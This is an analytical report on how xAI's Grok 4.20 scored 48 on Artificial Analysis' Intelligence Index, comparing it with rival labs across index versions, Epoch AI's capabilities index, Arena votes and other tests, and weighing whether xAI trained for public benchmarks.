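| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 51 | 11 December 2025 | 89 |

By this measure, xAI was about three and a half months behind Google and Anthropic, and at least three months behind OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is a minimum because GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than Grok, and an earlier OpenAI model may already have reached 48.

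The lag behind Google would be 91 days if we used 17 February, when Grok 4.20 first appeared in the app. But the March date is fairer, because xAI was still updating the app version and Artificial Analysis scored the March API model. These are gaps between public releases. Labs hold finished models back for different lengths of time, and a lab's unreleased work could be further ahead or behind.

Google's score rose from 48 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 57 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 93 days, so xAI was roughly one Google release behind.

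Later descriptions of xAI are consistent with this. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX and Meta as "long stuck in AI's second tier". The same week, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that Grok 4.6 had brought the company "back to the intelligence frontier".

### Was xAI short of computing power?

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, but it labels both figures speculative.

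A rough figure for GLM-5 follows from what Zhipu has published. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, where the active parameters are the ones the model uses for any given token. GLM-5 has 40 billion of them, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

Grok 4 would then have taken about 70 times as much computing as GLM-5, which scored eight points higher seven months later. The ratio is too high if the estimate for Grok 4 includes practice on problems after the main training run, because the GLM-5 calculation leaves that out. Zhipu also had seven more months of published research to draw on. Even so, a ratio that large makes it unlikely that a chip shortage was holding xAI back. The amount of computing that went into Grok 4.20 is unknown, and xAI may have chosen to make it smaller and cheaper than Grok 4.

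SpaceX also acquired xAI before the API release, and gu-log had covered the acquisition before reporting the score. A benchmark result can't show whether the merger helped or distracted the lab.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the closest thing to an independent check on the score of 48. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, because the index adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty.

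| Model | Intelligence Index v4.0 | ECI | ECI uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 156.2 | 153.7–163.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 48 | 154.3 | 148.8–161.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 148.4 | 145.5–154.7 |
| Grok 4 | 42 | 147.1 | 144.7–153.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 146.6 | 143.6–152.7 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 146.5 | 143.8–152.3 |

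xAI is fourth on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), just behind the three American leaders. Grok trails GPT-5.4 by two points. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. Progress may have sped up since then. Epoch AI also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. At that rate of two points a month, Grok would be only one month behind. Release dates give a slightly longer lag, because GPT-5.2 Pro, the first model in the list to match Grok's ECI, came out 68 days before the Grok 4.20 app beta.

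The two indexes differ most on GLM-5, which is ahead of Grok on the Intelligence Index but almost eight points behind it on the other. The choice of tests explains at least part of this. GLM-5's rating for office work was about 350 Elo points above Grok's, which gave it an advantage of nearly three points on the Intelligence Index, more than its whole lead over Grok.

Grok's score of 154.3 warrants some caution. Epoch AI gives each model a single score even when it has results from several settings, and its entry for Grok 4.20 doesn't specify a variant, so the score may not describe the model that got 48. The uncertainty range also extends unusually far down, to 148.8. If the true value were that low, Grok would be level with Kimi K2.5, much as it is on the Intelligence Index.

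Epoch AI gives the newer Grok 4.3 Beta only 148.9, which would make it far worse than Grok 4.20. But Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 beat the April revision of Grok 4.20. At least one of the two ECI scores is probably far off, and I suspect Grok 4.20's 154.3, if only because its range is wider.

### Votes by users

On the website Arena, visitors type a prompt, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the ratings by company as of March. The standard Elo formula converts them into the share of votes xAI should win against each rival.

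| Company | Arena rating, March 2026 | xAI's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 49% |
| xAI | 1,495 | |
| Google | 1,494 | 50% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 52% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 57% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 60% |

xAI was second, although voters could barely tell the top four apart. The rating probably belongs to a version of Grok 4.20, but not necessarily the one Artificial Analysis scored.

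Voters can favour a model that does worse on exams, because most people don't ask exam questions. If both models can write an email or explain a recipe, the voter chooses by tone, length and layout. Voters also miss mistakes they would have to look something up to catch.

A small example shows how much style can matter. Suppose model A answers 95% of prompts correctly and model B only 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right or both are wrong on 81.5% of prompts. Only B is right on another 4.25%. If voters always spot the right answer when there is just one, and otherwise prefer B's style 60% of the time, B wins

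4.25% + 0.6 × 81.5% ≈ 53%

of the votes. B makes three times as many mistakes, yet its rating would be about 22 points higher than A's, which is the whole distance between Anthropic and OpenAI in the table.

Arena's votes are useful because they measure whether people like a model's answers to their own questions, which no test in the Intelligence Index does. But a vote on a single reply reveals little about whether a model can finish a two-hour programming job, so xAI's second place on Arena doesn't contradict its fifth place on the index.

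### Other tests

METR, an organisation that studies how well AI agents work on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026 and includes Grok 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Grok 4.20. The omission is not evidence of how capable Grok 4.20 is, since METR warns that its list is incomplete because it has limited staff and a single evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

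Vals AI tested the reasoning variant and found Grok 4.20 generally better than earlier xAI models, but that finding doesn't show how xAI compared with other labs.

xAI's most flattering result came from an IQ test. The website TrackingAI gave models the Mensa Norway puzzles, and Grok 4.20 in "Expert Mode" tied for first with GPT-5.4 Pro at 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 141. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) reports the same tie. But 145 is the test's maximum score, so the test can't separate models that reach it. The puzzles are also on the public web, where developers may have collected them as training data. Expert Mode is a setting in the Grok app, so this was a different product from the API model.

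### Would the multi-agent variant have scored higher?

Artificial Analysis left out the multi-agent variant, xAI's strongest product. That variant may well have scored higher, but probably not by enough to match Google and OpenAI.

The two agent tests and Terminal-Bench Hard, which together make up about 42% of the index, depend on tools that the multi-agent variant doesn't accept. Even if it had matched the ordinary variant on those three tests, it would have needed to score an average of about 15 percentage points higher than the ordinary variant on all the others to reach 57. The ordinary variant already scored above 80% on two of those others, IFBench and GPQA Diamond.

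Epoch AI has scored four of OpenAI's Pro models alongside the standard versions, which gives some idea of what extra computing per answer can achieve.

| Model | Standard ECI | Pro ECI | Gain | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 154.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

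A gain of this size would have shortened xAI's three-and-a-half-month lag but not eliminated it. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's method may differ from xAI's and the uncertainty ranges within each pair overlap.

xAI's own record with such systems is thin. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried Grok 4 Heavy, an earlier Grok that spends extra computing on each answer, on 48 research-level mathematics problems. It did worse than GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro itself solved only six of the problems when Epoch AI ran it through the API, so differences on this test come down to a handful of answers.

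The objection also applies to xAI's rivals. The two scores of 57 belong to the standard GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but OpenAI and Google also had heavier systems. *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If Artificial Analysis had ranked every lab by its most expensive system, the leaders' scores would probably have risen too.

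## Can the 48 be compared with earlier and later Grok scores?

The 48 can be compared only with other scores from version 4.0 of the index, which include those of Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, the April revision of Grok 4.20, and Grok 4.3. Other Grok scores come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Date of score | Index version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.0 | 73 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 3.0 | 65 |
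| Grok 4 | March 2026 | 4.0 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | March 2026 | 4.0 | 48 |
| Grok 4.20 v2 | April 2026 | 4.0 | 49 |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | 4.0 | 53 |
| Grok 4.3 | July 2026 | 4.1 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 4.1 | 54 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 4.1 or 4.1.1 | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 v2 | October 2026 | 4.3.2 | 26 (estimate) |

On the same version of the index, Grok 4.20 Beta beat Grok 4 by about seven points, and Grok 4.5 beat Grok 4.3 by 16. A reader who overlooked the version column would wrongly conclude that xAI's models got much worse between July 2025 and March 2026, and that Grok 4.5 was only one point better than Grok 4.3.

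### How Grok 4 went from 73 to 42

Grok 4 had the highest score on the index when xAI released it in July 2025. The index, then at version 2.0, included two sets of school competition problems, MATH-500 and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). According to the index's version history, Artificial Analysis replaced those two sets with IFBench and the 2025 AIME on 5 August, added the long-document test AA-LCR the next day, and added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom on 2 September. Grok 4 scored only 54% on IFBench and 38% on Terminal-Bench Hard, so its average fell to 65.

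The leading model in December 2025 scored 73 on version 3.0. Grok 4 had earlier scored 73 too, but on a different version, and by December it was about eight points behind the leader.

The January revision lowered Grok 4's score much further. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro (a general-knowledge test with ten options per question), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and the 2025 AIME. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* that the best models had reached about 90% on MMLU-Pro and 97% on the AIME. A test is saturated when the top models all score near its maximum, so it adds a similar number of points to each of their scores and does little to separate them.

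The replacements were GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, which make up just over a third of version 4.0. Grok 4 averaged about 25% on these three tests, compared with about 50% on the seven tests that Artificial Analysis kept.

New tests can also become too easy quickly. In January 2026 the best model solved fewer than 12% of the CritPt physics problems. By October, seven leading models could each solve 30 of the 70 problems in a revised CritPt on all five attempts. Some of the improvement came from a code tool that the models lacked in January. Artificial Analysis now counts only the other 40 problems.

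### The Groks on version 4.0

The April revision, Grok 4.20 v2, scored 49. The margin of error is about one point, so the total alone doesn't show that v2 was better than the March model. According to Artificial Analysis, v2 did better on tests of office work and slightly worse on tests of customer support.

With the weights of version 4.0, the changes come to:

| Component | March model | Grok 4.20 v2 | Effect on the index |
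|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1062 | 1179 | +1.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 78% | 83% | +0.3 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 96.5% | about 93% | −0.3 |
| IFBench | 82.9% | 81% | −0.1 |

The four effects add up to about 0.9 points, which would take the March model's 48.5 to 49.4. Any changes on the remaining tests must have roughly cancelled out. With a lead of 117 Elo points, v2 should win about two-thirds of its office-work comparisons with the March model. That was a real improvement for a developer who wanted reports and spreadsheets, but it had little effect on the index.

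Grok 4.3 followed on 30 April and scored 53. Most of its four-point lead over v2 also came from office work, where a gain of another 321 Elo points added 2.7 points to the index. A five-point gain on τ²-Bench Telecom added 0.4. Its higher accuracy and higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience cancelled each other out.

Rivals were improving too. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first with 60. xAI was nine points behind the leader in March and seven behind at the end of April. Two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, were still a point ahead of Grok 4.3.

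### What changed in June

On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which gives more weight to agentic tasks. It dropped IFBench, which it considered saturated, three months after Grok 4.20 Beta set the record on it. It also replaced τ²-Bench Telecom with τ³-Banking, a harder test of customer support at a bank, and moved to newer versions of Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA.

| Component | Weight in v4.0 | Weight in v4.1 |
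|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval-AA, then v2) | 16.7% (inferred) | 20% |
| Customer support (τ²-Bench Telecom, then τ³-Banking) | 8.3% (inferred) | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench (Hard, then 2.1) | 16.7% (inferred) | 16% |
| IFBench | 6.25% (inferred) | 0% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 6.25% | 8% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 6.25% | 4% |
| The other five tests | 39.6% (inferred) | 38% |

Grok 4.20 Beta earned about 18 of its 48.5 points from customer support, IFBench and non-hallucination. Under the new weights, the same non-hallucination rate would be worth 3.1 points instead of 4.9, and IFBench would be worth nothing. The best τ³-Banking score in early July was 33%, which was worth only 4.6 points, so the three areas together could contribute no more than about eight.

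Grok's rivals lost points there too, so the effect on the gaps was smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had done almost as well as Grok on customer support and not much worse on IFBench. Grok 4.20 Beta would have fallen about one point further behind Gemini without its leads on those two tests and with less weight on non-hallucination. It would have lost nearly three points against GPT-5.4, though that figure depends on an estimate of GPT-5.4's hallucination rate.

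Grok 4.3 is the xAI model with a score on both versions. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 in July. That was 16 points above Grok 4.3, so Grok 4.3 had 38.

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.0 | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
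| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 38 | −15 |

Grok 4.3 fell the furthest of these six. It went from one point ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to six behind, though neither model had changed. It lost almost seven points from the removal of IFBench and the lower weight on non-hallucination, and at least another 3.6 from the switch to the banking test. But Gemini lost more than nine points from the same three changes, so they explain only about one point of the difference between the two models' falls. The rest must come from how Grok 4.3 did on the newer tests.

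### From 8 points behind GPT-5.4 to 13

In late October, Artificial Analysis listed estimated scores of 26 for Grok 4.20 v2 and 39 for GPT-5.4. The two models had scored 49 and 57 on version 4.0, so the gap between them had grown from 8 to 13 points.

Both estimates almost certainly belong to version 4.3.2. The GPT-5.4 listing dates from two days before version 5 came out on 27 October. The Grok listing dates from the day of the launch, but its first eleven results match the eleven components of version 4.3, including three tests that version 5 dropped. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) also labels a set of index scores from 24 October as 4.3.2. Raschka adds that some model pages carry an estimate while independent testing is pending. The 13-point gap is therefore less certain than the eight-point one.

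MiMo-V2.5-Pro also fell further behind GPT-5.4, so the wider gap doesn't mean that Grok 4.20 had been overrated more than other models of its class. On version 4.0, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 54, three points behind GPT-5.4 and five ahead of Grok 4.20 v2. On version 4.3 it scored 26, according to Artificial Analysis, which put it 13 points behind GPT-5.4 and level with Grok 4.20 v2. The two minor updates after version 4.3 changed only the judges and the way the firm fits Elo ratings, so these scores should be close to comparable.

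More likely, harder tests widened the gap between OpenAI's models and the next tier. By September the index included AA-Briefcase, in which a model works on weeks-long business projects with thousands of source files, and GDP.pdf, which gives no credit for an answer that misses even one of an expert's criteria. A model that does most of a job well can score badly on tests like these.

Even a minor revision to the index can change a model's score. Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, but by mid-August Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 at 61 and called that a five-point gain, which puts Grok 4.5 at about 56. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rose two points, from the 60 and 59 that DeepLearning.AI gave in *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The likely cause is version 4.1.1, an August update with a new dataset and grader for τ³-Banking. A rise of 14 percentage points on that test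 would add two points to the index, and the best score on it rose from 33% to 51% between July and August.

### Did xAI train for the tests?

A lab can train its model on the questions from a public test. It can also write thousands of similar exercises and train on those, which is harder to object to because practice with spreadsheets may make a model better at using them. Both methods raise the score, and they are hard to tell apart from outside the lab.

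Most of version 4.0 of the index was open to gaming. Only AA-Omniscience, with its mainly private questions, and CritPt, with its private answers, were protected, and together they made up about 19% of the index. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the private share to 40% "to prevent gaming". The share rose to 45% with version 4.3 and 60% with version 5. The firm clearly considers gaming a serious risk, but it doesn't accuse xAI or any other lab of it in its announcements.

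The timing of Grok 4.20 Beta's gains gives some reason for suspicion. About half of its improvement over Grok 4 came from τ²-Bench Telecom and IFBench, where its score rose by 29 percentage points. Artificial Analysis added both tests to the index in the two months after Grok 4's release, so xAI knew that they counted when it trained Grok 4.20.

Other results suggest that the lab wasn't simply trying to raise its index score. A lab with that aim would have started with Terminal-Bench Hard, which joined the index on the same day as τ²-Bench Telecom, is just as public and has twice the weight, but Grok 4.20 Beta hardly improved on it. Gemini scored within a percentage point of Grok on τ²-Bench Telecom, so a high score on that test was not unusual. Grok's other record, for non-hallucination, came from a test whose questions are mostly private.

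Grok 4.20's tie with MiMo-V2.5-Pro on version 4.3 is further evidence in xAI's favor. If xAI had inflated its March score more than other labs did, Grok should have lost ground to MiMo as the private share grew, but it gained ground. This evidence is weak because it rests on one rival and an estimated score. Grok 4.3's 15-point fall in June is equally weak evidence for the opposite, since a model can do worse on a harder test without having trained for the easier one.

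Nothing here shows that xAI trained on test questions. The IFBench gain most deserves a check, which would take little work. Someone could write a few dozen new rules of the same kind and test Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 Beta on them. If the gap stayed near 29 points, Grok 4.20 Beta had learned to follow instructions, but if it shrank to five or ten, most of the improvement was specific to IFBench.

Private tests have drawbacks too, because outsiders can't check them for wrong answers or judge whether the tasks are realistic. The largest new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, belongs to Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, and readers have to trust that its hidden tasks don't suit some models better than others. The questions also aren't completely secret, because Artificial Analysis has to send them through each lab's API to run the test. The answers do stay hidden, which matters more.

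### Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and version 5

xAI's next two models were much stronger. Grok 4.5 came fourth on version 4.1 in July, behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and ahead of every Google model. It had the best score of any model on τ³-Banking, and its GDPval-AA v2 rating of 1543 was also the fourth highest. Running it cost 31 cents per index task.

Grok 4.6 came out five weeks later and scored 61, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62) scored higher. The cost per task had risen to 84 cents, though basic token prices were unchanged.

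Office work was the main weakness of Grok 4.20 Beta, but it had become a strength by Grok 4.6, which had a rating of 1753 on GDPval-AA v2, second only to Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 also did well on private tests. On AA-Briefcase, only the Claude Opus 5 family was clearly ahead of it. On AutomationBench-AA, which uses hidden tasks across simulated business software, it scored 66.7%, second to GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. These results are good evidence that Grok 4.6's ability is real. They don't show the same for Grok 4.20 Beta, the March model, because it was trained differently and never came close to this level in office work.

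By 4 September, after Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, xAI had fallen to fourth among labs on version 4.2. Later that month, on version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked sixth among models with 47. Grok 4.6 can't have scored higher than that, so its score had fallen at least 14 points from 61 in about a month, mostly because of the new tests.

On version 5, xAI is outside the leading group. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the 27 October launch that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. No Grok model could therefore have scored above 50 on that date, and none led any of the nine tests. The best models have improved since then. By 3 December, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest public model on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Progress Index. Unless xAI has released something much better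 than Grok 4.6, it is further behind than it was in August.

### The Progress Index

Version 5 also widened the gap between open-weight models and the leader, from three points on version 4.3 to 12. A chart of Intelligence Index scores over time would show a sudden drop at the switch to version 5, with no way to separate the effect of new models from that of new tests. Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index on the same day as version 5 to put models from different years on one scale.

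Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an "item response theory estimate of general capability" across the firm's tests. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in detail. The method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is, both in the same units. In a common form, a model of capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* should score

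1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

If *s* = 1 and an old model scores 50% on an old test while a newer model scores 73%, the newer model is one unit more capable. If the newer model scores 27% on a harder test, that test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability. A third model that scores 50% on the harder test is then one unit more capable than the second and two units more capable than the first. The first and third models can be compared, although they never took the same test, because the second took both.

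The link only works if enough models have scores on both the old tests and the new ones. Artificial Analysis still runs some tests that have left the index, including IFBench, which helps. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and this assumption fits Grok 4.20 Beta poorly because its results on the two agent tests are lopsided.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index to convert gaps in scores into time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so open-weight models were about three months behind. The scores of Grok 4 (73), Grok 4.20 Beta (48) and Grok 4.6 (61) can't show how xAI's distance from the leaders changed over a year, but the same calculation for those three models would.

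Until someone does that, Epoch AI's index is a rough substitute. Grok 4 scores 147.1 on it and Grok 4.20 scores 154.3, a gain of about seven points in eight months. At Epoch AI's average rate of 14 points a year, the best score would have risen by about nine in that time. This fits with xAI having led in July 2025 and lost some ground by March 2026. But Grok 4.20's score is uncertain enough that the true gain could be anywhere from two to 14 points, and at the upper end xAI would have been catching up.
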